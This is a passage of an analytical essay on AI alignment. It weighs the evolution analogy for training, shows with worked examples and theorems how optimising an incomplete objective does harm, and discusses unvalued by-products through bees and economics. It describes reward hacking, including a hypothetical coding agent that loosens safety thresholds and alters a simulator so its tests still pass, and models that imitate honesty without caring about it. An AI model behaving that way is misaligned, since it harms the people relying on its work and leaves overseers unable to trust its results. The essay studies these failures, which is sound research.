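which is highest at p = 0.8. Each copy in that mixture succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), yet the line outgrows any other. If the same agents later go into a test environment that rewards nothing but the task, selection favours abandoning the rule. In the learning version of the model, more experience under human rewards makes this slower to happen. Brennan and colleagues stress that a badly designed or manipulated environment can teach bad conduct just as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct.

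The breeding post goes too far when it claims that trainers have "complete control over the reward function". Trainers can write any function they like, but it can respond only to what they can measure, which in the shop's case was stars. Training still differs from natural selection, because trainers can change the function when they see a bad result, as a breeder who sees hens fighting can change the rule next season.

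### Four processes side by side

Some people still defend the older comparison on mathematical grounds. *Genes did misalignment first* calls the two processes analogous and cites a set of conditions, worked out by Oly Sourbut, under which natural selection and gradient descent give the same outputs for the same inputs. A simple calculation shows why such a result is possible. Suppose mutations δ are small and random, with variance σ² in every direction, and that a mutant's share of the next generation is proportional to 1 + δ·∇f, where f is the logarithm of fitness. The average change among the survivors is then

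E[δ(1 + δ·∇f)] = σ²∇f

This points in the direction of steepest improvement, as a gradient step does. But it is only an average, and in a real population chance can easily outweigh the effect of a small slope, while gradient descent calculates every slope directly. The calculation also does not cover what the process is adjusting, which is the subject of Pope's objection.

| Process | What it adjusts | Information per step | Who chooses the criterion | Can it represent the intended concept? |
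|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common each gene variant is | A handful of bits per generation | Nobody | Not in the genome, which has no innate idea of fitness |
| Selective breeding | Gene variants, mostly ones the stock already has | Also very little per generation | The breeder, who also sets the surroundings | Not in the genome; a dog has no innate idea of what people want from a companion |
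| Lifetime learning | Connections in one brain | Unknown, but perhaps a billion or more updates in 20 years | An inborn reward system; parents and teachers control only part of the surroundings | Yes, once the person has learned it |
| Gradient descent | Every parameter of a network | A slope for each of billions of parameters, for every batch of data | The developers, within what they can measure | Yes, if the training data convey it |

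No row matches gradient descent in every column. Lifetime learning is most like it in what gets adjusted, and breeding is most like it in who chooses. A "yes" in the last column means only that the concept is available to the agent, not that the agent acts on it. For example, people who understand genetic fitness still use contraception.

### Whether Pope proves "no evidence"

Critics of Pope's essay mostly accepted that training differs from selection but objected to the word "no" in his title. They argued that if human abilities had grown steadily for millions of years, and people planned their lives around spreading their genes, AI forecasters would have found this reassuring, so the opposite observation must be at least slightly worrying. Pope answers that once the mechanism behind an event is known, and is absent from AI, the event provides no further evidence about AI. This logic is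 sound, but it requires the explanation of the event to be complete.

The most serious objection to explaining the human jump by a wider channel for passing on information is that many animals also pass on more than genes. Their young imitate them, hormones in the womb carry signals, and parents leave behind surroundings they have altered, such as a beaver pond. If getting information past the genome is so useful and so common, it is odd that no species before humans made the 100,000-fold gain. On a rival account, the jump came when practices and ideas began to spread from brain to brain and to evolve in their own right. This process was much faster than genetic evolution, and it led to fire, language and trade. In that case the jump was more like a lucky discovery than the widening of a channel, and nobody knows whether AI systems could make a similar one.

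Pope's defenders can reply that the animal channels are very weak compared with speech. A young beaver that inherits a pond, for example, does not inherit an explanation of dams. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the jump came when it did. A commenter beneath Pope's essay also mentioned a second jump, the rise of complex farming societies, which came long after people had culture. Pope's explanation covers only the first jump, so it is a weak basis for ruling out others.

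Pope's three conditions may also be too strict. A learner inside an AI system could cause trouble if it learned faster than supervision could correct it, even if it were not deliberate, obvious or a billion times stronger than its training process. Current models that reason at length before answering do a great deal of work between parameter updates, and how closely this resembles Pope's unsupervised learner is an open question. Pope does not rule out a fast rise in abilities from AI systems speeding up AI research or gathering their own training data, though he expects this to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to test in advance.

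If an agent's values depend so heavily on the details of its training, then one model's good behaviour doesn't guarantee the next one's, because each new model is also a separate training run. Pope responds by listing eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability. He expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs, and suggests testing some chosen at random. Those tests would be useful, but success would show that the techniques keep working across changes among systems of roughly similar ability, and his critics are worried about much more capable ones.

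### One bottleneck, two conclusions

Yudkowsky and Soares also think gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they draw the opposite lesson. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It, starts with the size of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion bases. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection adds information to the genome slowly. On the simplest count, if one offspring in four breeds, that selection adds at most two bits, although sexual reproduction complicates the calculation. By contrast, Llama 3.1 405B, an open large language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times the size of the genome.

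Critics argue that selection failed to make people want fitness because the genome can specify so little about an adult mind. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could specify an organism that, as an adult, would reliably want something so abstract in any environment. If so, selection's failure to produce one is very weak evidence about training, which adjusts the mind directly. The equivalent task for AI developers would be to produce a well-behaved system by choosing only the network's layout and the training program's settings, which nobody is trying to do. The breeding post adds that a language model can already define inclusive genetic fitness, so the network contains the concept that the genome lacked.

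Yudkowsky and Soares think the same narrowness is why some people are honest. Early humans did better if others took them for honest friends. The genome had no room for complete instructions on when and how to lie, and people needed to look honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe. Genes for caring about honesty were a compact way to make people look honest. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can make a model look honest without making it care about honesty. A model can also learn to predict how humans talk about friendship without feeling friendship, just as a person can predict what a drunk will say without getting drunk.

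Both readings of the bottleneck are coherent, because extra capacity leaves room for both the intended concept and a convincing imitation of it. A system trained to be truthful in a thousand kinds of conversation could learn to be truthful everywhere, or it could learn a patchwork of rules that gives the right answer in those thousand kinds and something else elsewhere. A very small system may have room only for the first solution, but a large one has room for either, and both would get the same training score.

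The critics' argument therefore also requires that training tends to connect the concepts a model has learned to what it does, including in conversations unlike those in training. The breeding post argues that this already happens to a large extent. For example, models trained to help distressed users often recognise an irrational belief and gently point it out, though the post concedes that they sometimes validate the belief instead. *The Standard Analogy* gives a reason to expect this connection. Natural selection acted only on how many descendants an organism left over its whole life, so any odd drive that increased that number could survive. Trainers can check billions of individual outputs, which leaves less room for odd solutions.

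Yudkowsky and Soares need the opposite premise, that the patchwork is easier for gradient descent to find than real honesty, or close enough that training often ends up there. They grant that gradient descent keeps some preference for simpler solutions, and "be truthful" is simpler than a thousand separate habits. Their "wild guess" is that the models of 2024 were huge collections of fairly shallow patterns. Llama's 126 layers allow only about 500 consecutive steps of computation for each word or part of a word it produces. But models that reason in writing can chain many of these computations together, and by August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares found the newest systems somewhat less shallow.

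The argument also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's own case. A squirrel's urge to bury nuts and a person's sweet tooth are compact drives too, of the kind a tight genome favours. If a wide channel removes the pressure towards simple honesty, it should also remove some of the pressure towards simple drives that misfire. Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that good behaviour in training does not establish motives, which holds for both processes. But that point alone is not enough to predict which motives to expect.

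### Evidence in place of analogy

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that the comparison between training and evolution is out of date. In 2005, when there was little else to go on, the example of evolution may have deserved some weight, but researchers can now train a model, put it in unfamiliar conditions and watch what it does. Similarly, the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties is a reasonable starting point for guessing about the next one, but it would be absurd to use it to estimate casualties in the Russo-Ukrainian war, because even poor evidence about that war is more useful.

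A commenter on the post replied that evolution is only one example of a more general problem, though perhaps the best known. We cannot tell from a good training score what produced it or how the system will behave elsewhere. The commenter's argument rests on this general point and would hold without the example of evolution.

This reply is right, but it defends only a modest claim. As the commenter put it, strong predictions are unjustified "without studying it further and collecting more information", so the general point is itself a reason to run experiments. It also gives no estimate of how often trained systems go wrong outside training, or how badly. People used the evolutionary story to estimate both, but the two processes differ in too many ways for it to do so with any precision.

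The war example slightly overstates the strength of direct evidence. Casualty reports describe the same war whose casualties are being predicted, whereas tests describe today's models, and the worst forecasts concern later systems that can do far more. Using the tests to predict those systems is more like using the first months of a war to predict its last. That is still better than using an average over all wars, and its advantage over using squirrels is larger. The breeding post is optimistic about dogs, but it also recommends relying on direct evidence. It notes that training a network on something narrow can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. People's personalities rarely change this way, and neither breeding nor human learning would have led anyone to expect it.

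## The case that any incomplete objective does harm when pursued far enough

The comparison with evolution matters if the danger comes from the goals a system learns. But even a system that training has perfectly fitted to the objective its developers wrote down can do great harm if they left something out. On this view, the fault lies in the stated objective, and the harm gets worse as the agent gets better at pursuing it.

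### Wishes granted to the letter

In the Greek legend, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. He makes no exception for food, so his food turns to gold too. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a young magician enchants a broom to fetch water without setting a point at which it should stop. He has forgotten the word that stops it, and the house floods. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves go on fetching water. Both characters are rescued by someone who can still undo the order. In Ovid's version of the Midas story, a god lets him wash the gift away in a river, and in Goethe's poem the apprentice's master comes home and stops the brooms.

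The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, applied such stories to computers in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. This machine resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's maker of titanium cubes, except that it is doing what somebody asked, whereas the cube-maker acquired its goal by accident.

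The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that if an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when this happens.

### One budget, four services

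In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then raises the proxy step by step, as far as possible.

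If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute that its objective omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

A hypothetical town council divides a budget of 100 among roads, street lighting, libraries and parks. The town's welfare is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so extra money does less good the more a service already has. The council starts by spending 10 each on roads and lighting and 40 each on libraries and parks, giving a welfare of 2√10 + 2√40 = 18.97. It then hands the budget to a planning program told to improve roads and lighting, and the program moves money to them evenly from libraries and parks.

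| Roads and lighting, each | Libraries and parks, each | Program's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.32 | 18.97 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.65 | 18.97 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The program's score rises throughout. True value peaks at an even split, which is the best possible budget, and by the third row it has fallen back to its starting level. After that, the town would have been better off without the program, but someone watching only the program's score would not notice.

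Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use an example with similar arithmetic, in which a system chooses what to show people online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, which suggests that designers tend to leave out what is hard to measure.

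Moving money to roads and lighting helps the town at first because the next unit of money is worth about 0.16 to a service that has 10 and about 0.08 to one that has 40. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value of the next unit "sensitivity". They prove that the first steps always help if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and weights them correctly, and the robot optimizing it wastes nothing. If the council's proxy had included libraries and parks instead, the town would have lost value from the first step.

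The town's loss stops at 14.14 because spending cannot fall below zero. The main theorem, which concerns unlimited losses, has two conditions. First, states of the world that are far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Second, at least one unnamed attribute must be able to fall far enough.

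The effect appears with just two attributes whose amounts must add up to zero. Let each be worth 1 − e^(−s), where s is its amount, and let both start at zero, where they are worth nothing. If the robot raises the attribute named in its objective to 5, that attribute's value rises by 0.99, but the other attribute falls to −5 and its value drops by 147. If the robot keeps going, the loss from the other attribute grows without limit, while the named attribute's value never exceeds 1.

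The result depends on the first condition, which requires something like diminishing returns or rising costs. If the town's welfare were simply the total amount spent, a budget of 50 and 50 would be worth the same as one of 100 and 0, and moving money around would do no harm. Diminishing returns or rising costs are a reasonable assumption for many things people need, since extra gold does little for someone who cannot eat.

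In the same model, people can avoid this harm by changing the objective as they go. If the robot might waste resources, destroying a park to gain a metre of road, the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, people can do much better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose naming the most and least sensitive attributes each round and holding everything else constant. In the town, the program would first even out roads and libraries at 25 each, then lighting and parks, and reach the optimum of 20 in two rounds.

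Letting people revise the objective over time works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react and does not obstruct their revisions. The robot must also leave alone whatever the current objective omits, which is hard when nobody has a full list of the omissions.

### Means mistaken for ends

In the town, harm comes from leaving services out. If the council had given libraries and parks half their true weight, a program that fully maximised its score would have stopped at 40 each for roads and lighting and 10 each for libraries and parks. That split is worth 18.97, the same as the starting budget. Rough weights are tolerable in the town, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case in which a small error in the weights leads to the worst possible result.

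Their agent moves among three states. In the common state it earns nothing. In the intermediate state, which is a means of reaching the goal state, it loses 1 at every step. In the goal state it earns a large reward, M. The agent can choose to stay or move. A move out of the common state succeeds with a small probability, ε, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A move from the intermediate state always reaches the goal, and from the goal the agent goes back to the common state.

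Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round then takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do.

Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and sets the reward in the intermediate state at 5 instead of −1. A full round then earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore goes there and never leaves. Under the true reward, it loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible average in this environment.

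The false reward need not be as large as 5. The agent does better by staying whenever the reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here, less than a hundredth of the goal's value. But if the goal is worth 20 and ε is 1/15, a false reward of 1 leaves the agent working properly, and only one above 1.25 traps it.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent can reach the valuable states only rarely but can return as often as it likes to states that lead towards them and are worth little in themselves. The town's services have diminishing returns, so a program that gives libraries some weight keeps spending a little on them. The intermediate state, by contrast, gives the same reward on the thousandth visit as on the first, so the agent's best policy switches from one extreme to the other at the threshold.

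Engineers often reward intermediate steps because an agent learns faster from frequent rewards than from rare ones. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Another agent, learning to ride a simulated bicycle, earned reward for getting closer to its destination and rode in circles without arriving. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy, which is to take back the bonus when the agent moves away from the goal, so that circling earns nothing extra.

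The error is harder to avoid when a system learns the reward from people's choices. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people choose what is immediately rewarding, but they also consider where each option leads.

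Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by where they lead, this method learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state example with M = 100, it would score the intermediate state about 97 points above the common state, and the goal about 99 points above it. The learned reward is therefore almost as high for the intermediate state as for the goal, and an agent that maximises it will stay at the intermediate state.

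A similar failure occurred in a study by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in which an agent learned to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward function that another system had learned from people. To finish a level, the agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key, but the learned reward also favoured the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there. A less trivial, hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute and then lengthen the time. A system rewarded for each short success could keep setting short tasks instead of curing the patient, because a cured patient stops coming. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a responsible provider would notice and fix this, but think the system might then exploit another intermediate step.

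Inborn drives have the same structure. Marklund and colleagues note that evolutionary biologists explain the desires for food and play in much this way, as rewards that speed up learning by reinforcing means to reproduction. A person has few chances to reproduce but can eat something sweet every hour, much as in the three-state example. But hunger fades as an animal eats, so the animal seldom spends its whole life on that one drive. The agent's reward in the example does not shrink when it repeats a step, and a designer could prevent some of these traps by making it shrink.

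### How much a safe objective must contain

The same three researchers turned to more complex environments in March 2026. They acknowledge that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can typically fix it by changing the objective, but they worry about what happens when agents become far more capable. In one hypothetical case, a coding agent is assigned to reduce power outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

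This argument concerns objectives that score only outcomes and ignore how an agent achieves them. A result is catastrophic here if its expected value falls below a threshold set between two levels. The upper level is the best an agent could do with no information about its surroundings or about what people want. The lower level is what a highly capable agent would bring about if its goal carried no information about human preferences. Reaching the lower level takes competence, because an agent that acts simply or at random changes little and so stays near the upper level.

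Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain:

I ≥ D / p

Here I is the amount of information, in bits, that the objective carries about what people want. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by p accounts for safe outcomes the agent can't reach. If an agent can attain only one outcome in a million, an objective that identifies a single safe outcome is almost useless, because the agent probably can't attain it. The objective has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes before the agent is likely to be able to attain one.

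Whether this makes a safe objective impossible in practice depends on the sizes of D and p. Suppose value runs from 0 to 1, the threshold for catastrophe is 0.5, and the lower level, with a small allowance for variation, is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. For a coding agent, the researchers suggest much larger figures, with terabytes needed to specify a single outcome and millions or billions of such outcomes. By that estimate, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would be too small by a factor of at least a million.

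The larger figures are open to doubt. Describing one future in full may take terabytes, but D concerns the information needed to reach a safe future, which is far less if many futures are safe. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. That is unrealistic, since anyone who knows that a blackout in March is bad can infer that one in April is bad too.

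A second version of the theorem allows for groups of outcomes with equal value. The researchers argue that this would not help much, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. An agent may be almost certain to keep the power on even if it cannot bring about any particular future in which the power stays on. In that case, p for the whole group is close to 1 and the multiplier of a million disappears. The theorem is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much a system can generalise from what it knows of human preferences, and the researchers leave a fuller treatment of that for future work.

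They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of maximising its objective outright, the agent chooses its behaviour P to maximise

λ · (expected score) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the best behaviour available without any information, KL measures how far P departs from it, and λ sets how hard the agent pursues the score. At λ = 0 the agent ignores its objective, and as λ grows it becomes a maximiser. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some objective of that size and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than uninformed behaviour. (This requires that some of the seemingly best uninformed policies are in fact better than others.) Developers already do something comparable when they penalise a language model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, or stop its training early.

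The law guarantees that a good setting exists, but not that anyone can find it. The town has a good setting at 25 for each service, but nobody could identify it from the program's score. Researchers who have measured similar curves in trained systems needed a separate measure of true value to locate the peak.

### Worse than no agent at all

An objective can be imperfect without being dangerous, because an agent that falls short of perfection may still do a lot of good. Much earlier theory did not separate the two because it compared an agent with the best possible one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares the agent with a baseline, which is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, which makes it harmful but hardly catastrophic, so the paper adds a second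 reference point to give a sense of scale.

They call this second point orthogonal value, meaning the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Suppose a designer in *Minecraft*, where players build with blocks, has spent months on a city when the agent arrives. If every block then changed to a random type, the city would be gone, and probably nothing else that anyone wanted would replace it. That is far worse than the baseline but much better than what a malicious agent could do, such as rebuilding the city as giant spiders for a designer who is terrified of them.

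With V∅ for the baseline and V⊥ for orthogonal value, performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. In Marklund and colleagues' grid world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree η = 0.5.

This new reference point replaces the lower level in an early version of the March work, which depended on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. Marklund and colleagues dropped that level because it relied on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. The new one describes a ruined world but leaves open whether a misaligned agent would produce one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reserves "catastrophe" for the worst possible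 performance. That seems too demanding, since replacing a city with a paperclip factory would not qualify if something worse were possible.

One weakness of the 2026 definition is that V is an average over possible outcomes. In the grid world, a design with a 90% chance of scoring 10 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 averages 9. Because 9 is above the baseline, the design is not catastrophic to any degree under the definition, even though it has a 10% chance of wiping out everything people had gained. Most people would want to know about that chance separately.

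### What the models assume

The theorems about harm assume a fixed objective. In practice, developers revise objectives between versions, often in response to failures, which is why so many reward hacks have done little lasting harm. The March researchers accept that a designer can rule out any particular failure once somebody has identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance. Correcting failures afterward is enough as long as the first serious one leaves people able to correct it.

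A forum post, *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, raises the concern that developers align current systems once, for example by training them on people's ratings, and then release them without realigning them. Cross and colleagues study this situation by asking how strict a one-time test of an agent's values must be, given what people value, to keep out an agent whose values would lead to catastrophe. The relevant question for such an agent is how much it can do between corrections.

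The theorem assumes full maximisation, which is a strong assumption. The program benefits the town until roads and lighting have 40 each, and a merely competent program might never get that far. It is also unclear whether deployed models maximise anything. Developers usually stop training and freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, and the March researchers leave open whether a frozen model behaves as if it were pursuing an objective. Many failures don't involve effective pursuit of a goal at all. If a program deletes the library budget because of a software bug, that isn't evidence for the theorem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, rather than automatically blaming the objective.

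Objectives can also restrict actions as well as score outcomes. A rule against editing safety thresholds would block the grid agent's first strategy, however the objective defined an outage. Rules also have omissions, and an agent that is still trying to lower the count may look for an action the rule does not cover. But even a crude limit can prevent much of the harm. If the council had required at least 20 for every service, the program would have finished at 30 each for roads and lighting and 20 each for libraries and parks. That allocation is worth 19.90, almost the optimum, and the council could have set the minimum without knowing what libraries are worth, as long as it remembered to include them.

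Finally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes every attribute compete with every other for resources. This is often realistic. Where a firm profits by polluting the air, for example, governments may tax the pollution to give the firm a reason to count it. But pursuing an objective can also improve things it omits. Better roads bring more visitors to the parks, and the shop assistant's questions about model numbers exposed a faulty batch of kettles. The model cannot represent such benefits, because once all the resources are in use, an omitted attribute can rise only if something else falls.

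## The case that unvalued effects can be good and dependable

A bee visits flowers to drink nectar and gather pollen for the young in its nest. Some of the pollen on its body rubs off on the next flower and fertilises it. Nothing suggests that bees care whether plants produce seeds, yet most flowering plants depend on animals, mainly insects, to carry their pollen.

People who think unvalued effects can be good use the bee as a model. They argue that an agent can reliably produce a result it doesn't value, as long as that result lies on the easiest route to something it does value. Such an effect may even be safer than one that depends on goodwill, because it requires no understanding and doesn't stop when the agent's sympathies change. In the town budget example, whatever the program omitted could only lose, but a bee and a flower can both gain because pollen delivery is worth more to the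 plant than the little sugar water it gives up.

A foxglove keeps its nectar at the bottom of a long tube, so a bumblebee that enters through the flower's mouth to drink brushes against the parts that release or receive pollen. A foxglove that stopped making nectar would get fewer visits and leave fewer seeds, and a bee that ignored flowers with nectar would go hungry, so the arrangement lasts without anyone maintaining it.

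### Holes and empty flowers

Bees are indifferent to pollination, as their behavior shows when there is a shorter way to the nectar. Nectar robbers bite or pierce a hole near the base of a flower and drink through it, usually without touching the pollen. According to *Corolla Abscission Triggered by Nectar Robbers Positively Affects Reproduction by Enhancing Self-Pollination*, the pollinator does best by getting the most food for the least handling, while the plant does best by moving the most pollen.

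People have introduced European foxgloves to the mountains of Colombia. In *Novel nectar robbing negatively affects reproduction in Digitalis purpurea*, Mackin, Goulson and Castellanos (2021) found holes in 36 percent of newly opened flowers at one Colombian site and 48 percent at another. They knew of only one record of nectar robbing in Europe. In Colombia, birds called flowerpiercers probably make the holes, and bumblebees then use them. The same bumblebee often enters one flower by the mouth and drinks from the next through a hole.

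To measure the harm to the plant, Mackin and colleagues grew foxgloves in England and gave bees three hours a day to visit them. On some plants, they pierced every newly opened flower twice in that time. Flowers on these plants received 0.7 visits per hour, compared with 1.0 on the others, and the average visit lasted 6.6 seconds instead of 10.3. Fruits on the pierced plants held 511 seeds on average, compared with 824 on the others. The paper reports this as a 25 percent reduction, but its averages imply 38 percent. The amount of pollen leaving the flowers did not differ significantly.

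Nectar robbing doesn't always do a plant much harm. Valdivia and Orellana (2026) studied a Chilean shrub that hummingbirds pollinate in *Nectar Robbery by Native and Invasive Bumblebees Reduces Floral Rewards*. Pierced flowers held about a ninth as much nectar as intact ones, but the shrub set no fewer seeds. Robbing benefits comfrey, because it makes the petals drop in a way that helps the plant pollinate itself.

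Some plants also attract pollinators without rewarding them. *Colors for Resources*, a 2026 review, puts the share of orchids that offer no reward at 46 percent, while *Deceptive Cypripedium calceolus shares more floral scent compounds with co-flowering rewarding species* (2025) puts it at about a third of the species studied. Many of these orchids look like flowers that contain food and attract insects that have not yet learned the difference. Others imitate the shape and scent of a female insect so well that males try to mate with them. Deception of this kind depends on honest signals elsewhere, because if nearly all flowers were empty, insects would have little reason to visit any of them, including the orchids.

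### Mandeville's hive and Smith's butcher

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor living in London, used a fictional beehive to make a point about people. His poem of 1705, which he later expanded into *The Fable of the Bees*, describes a rich and powerful hive full of cheats. Its lawyers drag out cases for the fees, and its doctors care more about fame than about their patients. But luxury creates work for a million of the poor, and pride creates work for a million more. The bees constantly complain about one another's dishonesty until the god Jove loses patience and makes them all honest.

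Within half an hour the price of meat drops. Debtors pay what they owe, so the lawyers leave, and the locksmiths and jailers follow. People wear the same clothes all year, which ruins the weavers. The few bees who remain fight off their enemies, though many thousands die, and then move into a hollow tree.

In *The Grumbling Hive*, Mandeville writes that vice is beneficial "When it's by Justice lopt and bound". He compares it to a vine, which chokes other plants if it grows wild and gives wine only after somebody ties and cuts it. The Grub Street Project's *Bernard Mandeville (1670–1733)* quotes his similar remark that turning private vices into public benefits takes the "dextrous Management of a skilful Politician".

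The poem's economics are weak. Thieves do make work for locksmiths, but a hive without thieves could put that labour to better use. Mandeville avoids this difficulty by saying that every other trade was already full. He also admits that the honest bees live in peace and plenty, where everything is cheap, though plain. They have lost only splendour and military power, which a reader may not miss.

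Adam Smith's version, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), relies on ordinary self-interest rather than vice. He wrote that we expect our dinner not from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker, but from their regard to their own interest. He adds, in lines reproduced in New Learning Online's *Adam Smith’s ‘Invisible Hand’*, that we talk to them of their advantages and never of our own needs. The butcher feeds the town because that is how he earns a living. A customer who finds the meat bad can go to another butcher.

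Adam Smith's "invisible hand" comes from a passage in *The Wealth of Nations* about where merchants invest. A merchant prefers to support industry at home because it is safer for him, and he directs it towards the most valuable product because he wants to profit. In doing so he promotes a public interest that he never had in mind. Smith qualifies this claim, though people often quote it as a law of nature. In the text that Landow reproduces on the Victorian Web, Smith says that such a person "frequently" serves society better than when he really means to, and that it is not "always" worse for society that he didn't intend to serve it. Elsewhere in the book, he warns that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices.

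Good intentions can also have bad effects. In 1692 the philosopher John Locke opposed a bill to cut the maximum legal interest rate from 6 to 4 percent. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, he predicted that lenders and borrowers would evade the law and that borrowers would bear the cost. Where people obeyed it, he expected the borrowers it was meant to help to get less credit.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton analyzed both kinds of case together in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He pointed out that an unforeseen effect is not necessarily undesirable, and asked why people fail to foresee effects. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* lists his explanations, which include ignorance and error. Error includes repeating what worked last time without checking whether circumstances have changed.

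Merton also described an "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider any others. He gave Smith's merchant as an example. A strong moral commitment can also stop people considering other results. Some Protestants worked hard and spent little because they thought it right. They grew rich, and their wealth then undermined their austere way of life. Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers helped them to organise, which helped to prevent the misery.

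Merton's analysis explains why effects go unnoticed, but it does not establish whether an unnoticed effect is beneficial or harmful, or how long it will last.

### What ties a by-product to a goal

An unvalued effect is dependable when the agent cannot reach its goal more easily without producing it. A bumblebee pollinates a foxglove because it brushes against the pollen on its way to the nectar. If a bird has made a hole in the flower, the bee can get the same nectar with less effort and without touching the pollen.

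Unvalued benefits are also more dependable when those who receive them can reward or refuse the agent, or protect themselves. Beneficiaries that can do none of these have to rely on luck. Customers can leave a bad butcher the same day, while plants respond far more slowly, through selection. If nectar robbers reduce some foxgloves' seed production more than others', the less vulnerable plants will become more common over the generations, provided that their protection is inherited.

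The surroundings must also stay the same in the ways the effect depends on. When people took foxgloves to Colombia, the flowers' nectar became less well guarded because birds there could open them.

In the early 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the modern form of the first welfare theorem, which describes the outcome of self-interested behavior under ideal conditions. The theorem assumes that everything people care about has a price, everyone would like at least a little more of something, and nobody is big enough to influence prices. If supply equals demand in every market, no rearrangement can make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

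The proof is by contradiction. If a rearrangement could benefit Ann and harm nobody, her new basket of goods would have to cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket would have to cost at least as much as their present one, or they could have afforded something they liked better. Together, the new baskets would be worth more at current prices than everything the economy now provides. But profit-seeking firms have already chosen the most valuable output they can make at those prices, so the rearrangement is impossible.

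The theorem does not promise fairness, since one person could own nearly everything and the result would still hold. It also says nothing reassuring about effects that have no price. Suppose a factory sells its product for 10 a unit, which is also what a unit is worth to the buyers. When it is making q units, the next one costs q to produce. The factory keeps expanding until the next unit costs as much as it earns, at 10 units. But each unit also does 4 worth of damage to people downstream, and they have no claim on the factory. Counting everyone, the value of making q units is

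V(q) = 10q − q²/2 − 4q = 6q − q²/2

This is highest at 6 units, where it is 18. At 10 units it is 10, so leaving the river out of the factory's decision lowers it by 8.

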